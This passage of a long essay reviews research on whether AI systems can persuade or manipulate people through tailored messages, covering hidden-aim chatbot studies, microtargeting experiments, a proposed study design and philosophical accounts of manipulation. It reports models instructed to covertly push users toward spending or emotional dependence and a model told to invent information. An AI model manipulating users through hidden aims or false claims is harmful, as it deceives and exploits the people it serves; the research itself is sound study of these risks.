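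The hidden aims concerned emotional dependence on AI, overwork, privacy, spending and the user's view of the world. For example, a participant who asked whether to start investing might talk to a model instructed to encourage unnecessary spending, or to one instructed to point out cheaper options. Before and after the conversation, they rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high. A participant who said they felt lonely might talk to a model that encouraged them to rely on it, or to one that encouraged independence. Each conversation lasted five to ten exchanges, and the researchers revealed the hidden aim afterwards.

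Beliefs rose by an average of 3.3 points out of 100. The median change was close to zero, but the standard deviation was about 22 points, so the beliefs of many people barely changed while those of some changed a lot. The average is a poor measure of how persuasive the hidden instructions were because it combines conversations in which the model had opposite aims, and Shen and colleagues do not report the change for each condition.

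The four language models predicted these changes only slightly better than a single guess applied to everyone. Predicting a rise of 3.3 points for everybody, without using the conversations, would have given a typical error of about 22 points by the study's measure, while the models' errors ranged from 20 to 21.9 points. The results are more mixed than Shen and colleagues' abstract, which says that models systematically underestimate how much people change. Without profiles, GPT-4o predicted an average rise of 2.0 points, DeepSeek's model 3.2, Google's Gemini 5.5 and Meta's Llama 6.1.

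GPT-4o's predictions were best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the persuading model had a harmful aim and a profile of the participant. When it had a profile and a beneficial aim, all four models did worse, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that more obvious persuasion has more predictable effects. However, for three of the four models, the size of the errors did not differ significantly between conditions.

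The profiles covered age, income, moral values, personality and life goals, and they made no consistent difference to the predictions. One life goal was fame, which the questionnaire described as being well known, admired or recognised. Mara would probably have rated it low. Because people filled in the profiles themselves, the study did not test whether information about hidden motives would have helped.

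The study's predictions were also easier to make than the ones an influencer needs, because the models read the whole conversation, including the participant's replies, before estimating the result. Mara's adviser has to choose his words before she answers, which means comparing her likely reactions to several messages. Each participant in the study had only one conversation, so the study could not test that comparison for any one person. Participants also did not forecast their own changes of belief, so the results do not show whether the models could predict people better than people can predict themselves.

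### Reading motives too kindly

Language models also make systematic errors about motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave models a story about a doctor, Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. In different versions, Bauer keeps quiet, or reports the colleague to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. The models rated Bauer's possible motives from 1 to 6, and Wu and Shi compared these ratings with those of 867 people from earlier studies.

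When Bauer reported the fraud, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did, and his self-interest about one point lower. It also rated a wish to harm the colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did across the four versions. Nine other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, showed broadly the same pattern.

The difference was larger when Gemma explained a similar story about an insurance company in its own words. Depending on the version, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people suggested that the main character wanted to harm or embarrass his colleagues, but Gemma suggested this in at most 1 per cent of its answers. Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent when the researchers added a sentence giving him a grudge, but to no more than 7 per cent when the added sentence was about moving an armchair. Gemma could therefore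 attribute malice to the character, but rarely did so unless the story gave him a motive.

Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma's internal activity contained suspicions that were missing from its answers. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect each motive in that activity, using short texts that stated a character's motive outright. They then compared the probes' readings with Gemma's ratings. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the two did not differ significantly, which gave no sign of hidden suspicion. For duty and concern for others, Gemma's ratings were clearly higher than the probes' readings. If this is right, a developer could correct these inflated ratings by adjusting the model's answers, but this would not add suspicions that were never present internally. Wu and Shi could examine only Gemma in this way, and a probe can miss information that the model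 stores in another form.

The study uses human ratings as its standard of comparison, but these may be wrong too. People can be too ready to suspect others, and because Bauer is fictional, he has no true motive to check anyone's answer against. The study also concerns judgements about a third person, and Mara's wish for recognition is hardly malice. Still, it suggests that an assistant might accept her account of herself more readily than a human listener would, until she mentioned how much she enjoys her friends' admiration. The assistant could then flatter her effectively without having inferred the motive that made the flattery work.

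An older test found a similar tendency. *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 29 models could choose the most likely motives and actions of characters in 200 situations. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 80.9 per cent against the answers people had agreed on. The models tended to make the characters too rational and too idealistic, and had particular difficulty with the need for love and belonging. Asking them to reason step by step made most of them less accurate. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

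### Practising on simulated people

A developer could have a system practise on simulated people instead of using data on real ones. How well this works depends on how closely the simulations match human reactions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tested this with records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Language models played the court and received the evidence in stages. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should not affect the final verdict. But every model was more likely to convict when the strongest evidence against the defendant came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule.

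Besides motivated reasoning, the researchers asked the models to imitate other biases, including those in a rule from the economist Grether:

belief in a state ∝ (prior belief in that state)^α × (probability of the evidence in that state)^β

A person follows Bayes' rule if α, the weight they give their prior beliefs, and β, the weight they give new evidence, are both 1. A person with α below 1 gives too little weight to their prior beliefs, and one with β above 1 reacts too strongly to new evidence. Large models could roughly follow such rules, but small ones often couldn't. Training reduced the small models' errors by 26.5 per cent on settings outside their training range.

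In another experiment, small models that learned to persuade several kinds of simulated decision-maker changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models that had practised only on targets who followed Bayes' rule. This advantage held when the target was GPT-5-mini, but that is another language model, so the result does not show that the models with varied practice would be better at persuading people.

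The strongest link to real behaviour comes from verdicts in 56,623 cases. The researchers estimated α and β for the judge in each court session and gave these values to language models. The stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7 to 9.1 per cent better than when they had only a character description. But the persuasion game assumes that the court wants only to reach correct verdicts, so it attributes differences between judges to their reasoning. A judge who convicted unusually often may have given the evidence too much weight, or may have reasoned well and cared more about punishing the guilty than about sparing the innocent. A simulation could predict the judge's verdicts accurately without showing which explanation was true.

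## Whether messages tailored to the person persuade better

Personal information about Mara helps an influencer only if a message tailored to her persuades her better than a good message written for anybody. Researchers can test this by randomly giving some people a tailored message and others a generic one. They have mostly tailored messages to people's demographics, personality, values or opinions. The gains over a strong generic message are usually small, and several experiments found none.

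### How much the design of a message matters

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of choices persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or make a joke. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 people. The median correlation between the version people saw and how much it persuaded them was 0.10. If half the people in an experiment were persuaded, a correlation of that size would mean about 55 per cent of those who saw the more persuasive version and 45 per cent of those who saw the less persuasive one.

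The version of a message that works better on average can do worse in a particular case. For each choice between versions, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which the result of another similar study would probably fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, this range included results favouring either version. For example, adapting a message to its audience's culture had an average effect of 0.07 across 67 studies, but its range was −0.22 to 0.36.

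These averages might hide large effects on the right audience. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for such effects by calculating separate averages for particular audiences and kinds of message. The median of these averages was 0.07 when they specified one condition and 0.06 when they specified two, and the ranges were about as wide as before. Two versions of a message can both work well even if their effects differ very little, so these results don't mean that persuasion fails.

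Only two choices had a range entirely above zero: giving more evidence, with an average effect of 0.23, and a sales technique that opens with an oddly worded offer. Reminding people that they are free to refuse came close, with an average of 0.18. Like the adviser's compliment, this reminder appeals to people's wish to decide for themselves, but a persuader can use it on anyone without knowing anything about them.

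A 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and others pooled hundreds of experiments that matched messages to people's goals, values and other motives, and found that matching made messages more persuasive on average. This average is hard to interpret without knowing what the matched messages were compared with. A matched message can persuade better than a mismatched one because the match attracts people or because the mismatch puts them off, and researchers can only distinguish the two effects by including a neutral message.

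### Appeals to values and identity

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from values the audience already holds. In experiments by Feinberg and Willer, American conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection after reading a message about purity and contamination instead of the usual one about harm. Moral reframing is closer to self-narrative than demographic tailoring is, because people often describe themselves by their values. But a message can fit someone's values without mentioning what kind of person they are.

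Bryan and others (2011) tested an identity appeal shortly before elections. They asked some people how important it was to them "to be a voter" and others how important it was "to vote". Official records showed that more of the first group voted. The researchers proposed that the noun made voting a way to become a certain kind of person. In Prelec and Bodner's model of self-signalling, the noun would raise the value of voting by making it a more favourable sign of what one is like.

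Gerber and others (2016) tested the same wording in a larger field experiment during primary elections and found no effect on turnout. Bryan and his colleagues objected that those primaries had attracted little interest, so being a voter in them may not have seemed worth much. They could be right, but then the effect depends on conditions that the original experiments did not establish. The larger test is the better guide to what a campaign could expect from changing one word.

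Neither experiment tailored its message, since everyone in the identity group received the same noun. Mara's adviser, by contrast, picks an identity she already claims. Testing whether that helps him would require giving the same appeal to people who do and don't describe themselves that way.

### Tailoring to demographics

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts asked 8,587 Americans for up to ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. People in the first group each read a message tailored to between one and nine of their real attributes. The second group read messages tailored to false attributes, the third read messages written to persuade people in general, and a control group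 read nothing.

Across the issues, the generic message raised support by an average of 6.2 percentage points, the correctly tailored one by 4.8 and the falsely tailored one by 3.1. The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages could easily be due to chance. Tailoring to more attributes made no significant difference, and no single attribute worked better than the others. On sanctions against China and support for NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic one.

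Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find the opposite. They recruited 900 people for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant, and some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81.2 per cent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. Against GPT-4 without the information, the odds were only 21.9 per cent higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

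The 81.2 per cent figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it. To isolate the benefit of personalisation, GPT-4 with personal data should be compared to GPT-4 without it. The ratio of their odds, 1.812 ÷ 1.219, gives an advantage of about 49 per cent. Many readers nevertheless took the 81.2 per cent as the benefit of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

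The original article reported that this advantage was significant. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent, so personal data may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all. Only 150 people debated each version, too few to tell. The article also found almost no difference in writing style between the two versions, although their arguments may still have differed.

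*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared customised and interactive messages with a generic message on controversial American political issues. Neither kind was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

Changing what people do with money may be different from changing their politics. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg gave Americans a bonus of ten cents to keep or share among six cancer charities. Each participant saw six short social media posts, one for each charity. People wrote three of them and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Some posts were generic, and others were tailored to one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Falsely tailored posts addressed someone unlike the reader, so an older, religious, right-wing man would see an appeal to young,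 secular, left-wing women.

In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correct tailoring did not significantly raise donations above the generic level, while false tailoring lowered them. In the second, with 642 participants, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts and 11.0 per cent for falsely tailored ones. The gain from correct tailoring was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent per post.

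The second experiment used new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize. This could explain why tailoring worked better this time, since GPT-4.5's posts were the same as before. However, the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so the experiment doesn't establish that the writers' knowledge of their own group caused the improvement. The sums were also tiny, and people may respond differently to a tailored appeal for a hundred dollars because they have more reason to examine it.

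### Tailoring to personality, opinions and bodily signals

Personality traits might reveal more than demographics about how someone thinks. In four studies by Matz and others (2024), messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) says this was especially true for openness and extroversion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found that political advertisements tailored to personality had an advantage, though Eder and colleagues describe the individual effects as small.

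Some studies of tailored messages don't compare them with generic ones. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues showed 400 people advertisements tailored to traits such as openness and neuroticism. People chose the AI-written ones 51.1 per cent of the time and the human-written ones 48.9 per cent. This suggests that the AI wrote such advertisements about as well as people did, but it doesn't show whether either kind was better than a generic one.

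Eder and colleagues instead matched the persuader to the person. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-5 to act as an extrovert or an introvert and to take one side of a controversial topic, then had 1,000 people discuss the topic with it. Participants rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Sharing their personality had little or no benefit, and introverts rated the introverted assistant as less trustworthy and competent. Persuasiveness is difficult to judge from people's opinions of a speaker who already agrees with them. Mara, for example, might think highly of an assistant that agreed with her about markets without it changing her mind about anything.

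A persuader could also adapt to how someone reacts during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the researchers passed the measurements to the chatbot, secretly or openly, and told it to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. In the other two, the chatbot received neither the measurements nor this instruction.

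Before participants knew about the measurements, they rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all the conversations, participants moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's view on a seven-point scale when it adapted, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07. They moved towards its view in 25 of 47 conversations with adaptation and 12 of 46 without. After the researchers told participants about the measurements, the difference in persuasiveness ratings fell to 0.33 points. The disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or practice could also have contributed to the fall.

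The effects are large for a tailoring study, but they may have little to do with the heart measurements. The adapting chatbot also asked fewer questions. Its replies contained question marks 68 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the other chatbot. A more assertive chatbot might have been more persuasive without any sensors. Wei and colleagues could test this by giving the chatbot the same instruction with another person's measurements. If it persuaded people just as well, the benefit would come from the change in style.

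### Personal details against facts

The largest test of tailoring by AI used conversations about British politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, analysed the responses of 76,977 UK adults in three experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how much they agreed with a position on a scale from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the position again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

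The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the first experiment, they added the person's starting rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. Later they trained some models on conversations that included this information and facts such as age, education and party. They also trained a separate model, sometimes with the same personal information, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive.

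Together, these methods made the models 0.43 percentage points more persuasive, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal information accounted for less than a twentieth of that effect. The sample was large enough to show that personalisation probably helps, which smaller experiments could not establish, and that the benefit was slight.

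Other changes increased persuasion more than tailoring did. Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect added 2.3 points for the open-source models, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Conversation was also more persuasive than a single message from the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original change.

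Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the model's strategy. When told to provide plenty of facts and evidence, the model moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing and deep canvassing both did significantly worse than this basic instruction. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the person's views and listens before arguing. The result for moral reframing is compatible with Feinberg and Willer's, because they compared reframed messages with particular arguments from other values, a weaker comparison than a language model free to choose its own approach.

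The number of checkable claims was closely related to persuasion. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of change, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the predictable differences between experimental conditions in Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis. This evidence is strong but indirect, because a strategy that adds claims also changes the tone and structure of the conversation.

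When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling one model to invent information made its claims less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive.

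If these results carried over to investments, Mara's adviser might sell more by giving her twenty figures about the fund than by learning how she sees herself. He would then be influencing her through his choice of evidence rather than through an account of her character. But a randomly assigned political question may matter less to people's self-image than a decision they like to tell friends about.

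### Why the results conflict

Whether a tailored message looks successful can depend on what it is compared with. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts' correctly tailored messages raised support by 5.6 points, their falsely tailored ones by 1.0 and their generic ones by 8.4. Comparing only the two tailored versions would have shown a large benefit from matching people's attributes, but a campaign already using the generic message would have lost support by switching to the correctly tailored one.

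Comparing AI with people can cause similar confusion, as it did with Salvi and colleagues' figure of 81.2 per cent. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between language models and people (standardised effect 0.02, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). This can't settle whether personalisation helps, because only one of the seven studies, Salvi and colleagues', used it. The results also varied widely. A statistical model that accounted for the topic, the AI system and whether people could reply explained much of the variation, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that with only 12 estimates it may have fitted chance patterns.

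Another explanation is that most profiles contain too little about the person. The psychologists Teeny and Matz made this criticism of Hackenburg and Margetts, arguing that ten simple demographic facts should not be expected to do what rich psychological information can. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain this information. Both points can be true, because a person's party may predict their opinion of NATO very well without showing which argument would change it.

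A language model can also use a profile badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have written in stereotypes by reducing varied groups to their most common opinion. Asked to appeal to a religious woman of 60, it might write about grandchildren and church to someone who has no grandchildren and cares mainly about taxes. This would help explain why generic messages did so well, since GPT-4 could use the best available argument in them without making room for personal details that often didn't matter.

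The size of the loss from a mismatch affects how accurate an influencer has to be. If a correct guess about someone adds a certain gain over the generic message, and a wrong one subtracts a certain loss, guessing pays only when:

chance of being right > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages tailored to incorrect details about the person were about 3.1 points less persuasive than the generic message. If correct tailoring added one point, an influencer would have to be right about the person more than about 75 per cent of the time to benefit. Hidden motives are harder to check than age or party, so an adviser who appeals to the wrong wish could easily do worse than one who simply explains the fund.

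Conversations complicate the comparison because people reveal things as they talk. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the models without personal data could still respond to what participants wrote. The gain of 0.43 points therefore measures the value of having extra information before the conversation, and the value of adapting to someone's replies could be greater. In an example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised persuasion, a model treated a client's description of themselves as a "lab tech" as a sign of a scientific outlook, and helped them separate metaphor from reality. A chatbot without personal data could have done the same.

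Models may also persuade well without working out much about the target. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), human persuaders planned better than OpenAI's o3 in one version of a game where success depended on disclosing the right information to a target with fixed preferences. But o3 did better than people in an open-ended task with human targets who had their own values. Persuaders in that task could succeed by changing the target's values, so they had less need to find out what those values were.

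Finally, studies measure different outcomes. Hackenburg and Margetts point out that their study directly measured attitude change, while several of the studies their critics cite, including Matz's, did not. How people rate a message can also differ from how they act on it. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, even though tailored posts overall received more money. The correlation between ratings and donations was only 0.38. One participant in Wei and colleagues' study found the chatbot's points quite valid but did not change their mind.

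### Testing messages tailored to a self-narrative

None of these experiments gave a persuader someone's account of who they were, or a motive inferred from that account, and compared the resulting message with a strong generic one. Such experiments seem to be rare. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest by using people's written reasons for a political opinion, but a reason for supporting a tax is a small part of anyone's self-narrative. Shen and colleagues included life goals in their profiles but did not report whether the profiles made the conversations more persuasive.

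*Tailoring health messages to drinking motives* tested messages about alcohol fitted to people's motives for drinking, such as coping. People who read these messages had stronger intentions to drink less than a control group did, whether the messages described the benefits of drinking less or the harms of not doing so. The results also suggested that people with different motives responded differently to the two versions. But people endorsed these motives on a questionnaire, so a person who reported drinking to cope had already included that motive in their self-narrative.

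An experiment would need to compare the adviser's compliment with one written for everybody, to separate the effect of knowing Mara from the effect of flattery. "This suits people who think for themselves" may please almost anyone, just as "open-minded" pleased the New Yorkers whose answers Strandberg and colleagues had altered. If both compliments worked equally well, the adviser's knowledge of Mara would have made no difference.

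Researchers could first ask participants to describe some important choices in their lives and, on a separate day, to write stories about pictures. The first task would supply the self-narrative, and trained coders could use the second to infer a motive that the self-narrative left out. Some weeks later, participants would choose between two options of about equal value, such as two reputable charities, and receive one of five messages at random. All would contain the same true facts and be equally long:

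| Message | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Facts alone | The effect of a strong generic message |
| Facts and a general compliment | The effect of flattery that needs no personal information |
| Facts and a description based on the person's own self-narrative | The gain from knowing how they see themselves |
| Facts and a description based on another participant's self-narrative | The cost of a mismatch |
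| Facts and an appeal to the inferred motive | The gain from information missing from the self-narrative |

The main result would be what people chose, measured again a month later. The researchers could also ask participants why they chose as they did, and would need to compare their answers with those of the group that received only facts. If the third message changed choices but people explained their choices entirely by the facts, that would support the idea that this kind of influence feels like one's own reasoning.

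If the fifth message succeeded, that would show that the inferred motive helped to predict people's choices, but it would not prove that they had that motive, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give.

The experiment would have to be large. For a belief measured from 0 to 100, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's changes in belief and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. Groups of the size the formula gives have an 80 per cent chance of revealing a real difference of δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In Shen and colleagues' conversations, σ was about 22, so detecting a difference of two points would take about 1,900 people per group, and one point about 7,600. A difference of 0.43 points, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, would take about 41,000. Adjusting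 for people's starting beliefs can reduce these numbers, but experiments with a few hundred participants could detect only very large benefits from self-narrative.

Such a study also has ethical limits, because participants can't give fully informed consent if knowing the purpose would change how they respond. Researchers can ask them to agree in advance to messages based on personal information, without saying which message they will receive, and let them withdraw their stories later. Wei and colleagues concealed their sensing for two conversations, but they used everyday opinions, avoided personal decisions about health, money or safety, and explained the study afterwards. A test of hidden motives should be at least as cautious, and should exclude people in distress and choices that are hard to reverse.

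Explaining the study to participants afterwards would be unusually difficult. Researchers normally reveal what they concealed from participants, but here that would include telling someone that they seemed to want admiration more than they admitted. The participant might accept this inference even if it were wrong, as people accepted switched answers in the choice-blindness experiments. The researchers could explain that any inferred motive is a guess from a noisy measure, and let participants decide whether to see it. Publishing the results would also be risky. Hackenburg and Margetts released their data but shared the code of their targeting tool only case by case, and a tool that found people's unacknowledged motives would deserve more caution.

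These precautions would limit what researchers could learn, because the experiment would involve small choices, true messages and volunteers who knew that someone might try to influence them. It could show whether knowing a person's self-narrative makes messages more persuasive under those conditions, but not what an assistant might do with Mara's savings after a year of private conversations.

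## When influence through a self-narrative is manipulation

An experiment could show that the adviser's compliment made Mara more likely to buy the fund, but not whether he had manipulated her. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide, mostly with cases such as guilt trips, nagging and Iago's deception of Othello in mind. Influence through a self-narrative is harder to classify because Mara may reason from true premises, and the adviser may believe what he tells her and influence her openly.

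He can give her evidence about the fund, lie about its losing years, tell her the fund suits people who think for themselves, or remark that she seems to want credit for spotting it.

### Bypassing or subverting reason

Many philosophers have held that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The clearest examples would be hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as well as people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this definition is too narrow, since it excludes guilt trips, whose targets still think about what to do. Mara also thinks about the compliment. She considers herself independent-minded, hears that the fund suits such people, and concludes that it may suit her.

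The philosopher Eric Cave's idea of "motive manipulation" comes closer to her case. He defines it as influence that works through a person's unconscious motives rather than through the things she consciously favours. The compliment could qualify if Mara is unaware of her wish for recognition, but it is unclear whether it would if she is half aware of the wish and merely wouldn't admit it. Either way, appealing to this wish need not stop her from reasoning, because the compliment can please her and give her an argument at the same time.

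Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against even the weaker claim that manipulation either bypasses or subverts reason. In one of his examples, a candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The plan works only if the voters reason from their own values to the conclusion that he is like them, so he does not bypass their reason.

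Someone might reply that the manipulator subverts the person's reason, and Gorin considers several things this could mean. It could mean causing a state, such as panic, that disrupts her thinking. But a doctor who wants a patient to turn down a treatment can exploit a bias she already has, without causing panic, by telling her that 10 per cent of patients die instead of that 90 per cent survive. Subversion could also mean preventing a person's reason from serving her own goals and values. Gorin answers with the example of a man who believes that life would be worthless without God. His cousin, who hopes to inherit his money, gives him the best available arguments for atheism. The man reasons correctly from his own convictions and kills himself.

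Finally, subversion could mean leading people away from what they really have good reason to do. Gorin's counterexample is someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. He gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to earn your trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. You had good reasons to follow his advice, but Gorin thinks he still manipulated you. A manipulator cares whether a reason will work, not whether it is a good one, so he will use good reasons when they work best. Mara's adviser could do this by spending a year showing her honest fee tables so that she would later trust him about a bad fund.

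One could reply that the man with the lie only prepared to manipulate you and never did. Another reply is to change the account of manipulation. According to the Encyclopedia's March 2026 revision, Massimo Renzo agrees that manipulators use the target's reason. He holds that they intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits the compliment well, because even if the fund is good, Mara may buy it for what buying it seems to show about her.

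The Encyclopedia objects that such accounts have to choose among many notions of a reason. Which notion they choose matters a great deal for self-narratives, because in Prelec and Bodner's model of self-signalling, good news about oneself is part of a choice's value. The adviser has given Mara a reason to buy the fund if such news counts as one, but he has distracted her from her reasons if only fees, risks and returns count.

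### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

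People disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so Noggle uses the influencer's view of what is ideal for the target. This makes manipulation similar to lying, which depends on what the speaker believes rather than on what is true. It also means that influencers can always tell whether they are manipulating someone.

The adviser's lie is manipulation on this account, and so is deliberately leaving out the fund's bad years. Whether the compliment is manipulation depends on whether he believes both that Mara thinks for herself and that this is relevant to whether she should buy the fund. If he believes both, he isn't manipulating her, even if he is wrong. If he believes only that she thinks for herself, he is using a true statement as a red herring, which Noggle counts as manipulation.

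A salesman can come to believe that too, especially if he earns a commission. Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate anyone, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat doesn't lie. He adds that sincere influence can be wrong for other reasons. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear may even be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist to manipulate people.

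Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, thinks Noggle's definition excludes too many cases of manipulation. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group, hoping to make her afraid and stop her thinking clearly, because he believes this is the ideal state for her. He also imagines Egon, who is convinced other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his purposes. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions, but by Noggle's definition he can never manipulate anyone for his own benefit.

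One repair would be to require the influencer to consider what is good for the target from her point of view. Werner doubts that the account can include a plausible version of this requirement while remaining indifferent to whether the influencer's beliefs are justified. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard based on whether the target's state of mind really is faulty. The adviser's sincerity would then no longer clear him of manipulation. But applying this standard would require knowing how much Mara's independence really matters to the choice, and an adviser could manipulate her through an honest mistake.

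### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They call an influence hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become so. This explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't evaluate an influence they don't notice.

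Mara knows that the adviser is trying to sell her something, she may know about his commission, and she hears the whole compliment. But she may not notice that it appeals to her wish for recognition. In that case the adviser has concealed nothing, and the influence is hidden only because her self-narrative leaves out that wish. The same compliment would be an open influence on a friend who knew that he himself was vain.

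Whether the adviser manipulates Mara would then depend on how easily she could discover her own motive. There may be no definite answer to that, because people describe the causes of their choices accurately in some conditions and badly in others. Her mood could also make a difference, as could whether a friend had teased her about her motive that morning.

Even if she did notice, the compliment might still work. Noggle points out that people can know that someone is tempting them or playing on their emotions and still give in. The adviser could admit that he is flattering her, and she might enjoy being a client he can be so frank with. Werner reports that Susser and colleagues classify open influence of this kind as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. This keeps their definition consistent, but it excludes open guilt trips and nagging, which most people would call manipulative.

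Some philosophers say instead that the influencer's intention must be hidden. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always present intentions other than their real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that they be able to plausibly deny their real intentions. The Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and hides neither the influence nor the aim. Mara's adviser could be almost as open by telling her that he wants her to buy the fund and will earn 2 per cent if she does, but this doesn't seem enough to turn his compliment into honest advice.

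### Pressure

Nagging and guilt trips fit better with the idea that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. In an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986), a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him, without being convinced that it is the best course. Most philosophers who discuss such pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among others.

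Mara's self-image can make refusing unpleasant even though her adviser doesn't threaten her. In the earlier example of self-signalling, declining the fund would have convinced her that she wasn't independent-minded. The compliment therefore attaches a reward to buying and a penalty to refusing. The adviser could emphasise the penalty by adding that most people lose their nerve at this point. Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a weakness they think will leave the target unable to resist. By that standard, the remark about nerve would be manipulation if the adviser made it because he thought Mara couldn't bear to seem timid.

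Philosophers who count both trickery and pressure as manipulation have to explain what the two have in common. Noggle's more recent answer, from 2025, is that both cause the target to make a mistake. Trickery gives her a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets her to act against her own better judgement. The Encyclopedia notes that the claim about pressure is still disputed. Even if that claim is right, it may not fit Mara's case. If she bought the fund to avoid seeming timid, she could sincerely think that she had acted on her best judgement. Any mistake would have to be in how she reached that judgement.

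### Carelessness about reasons

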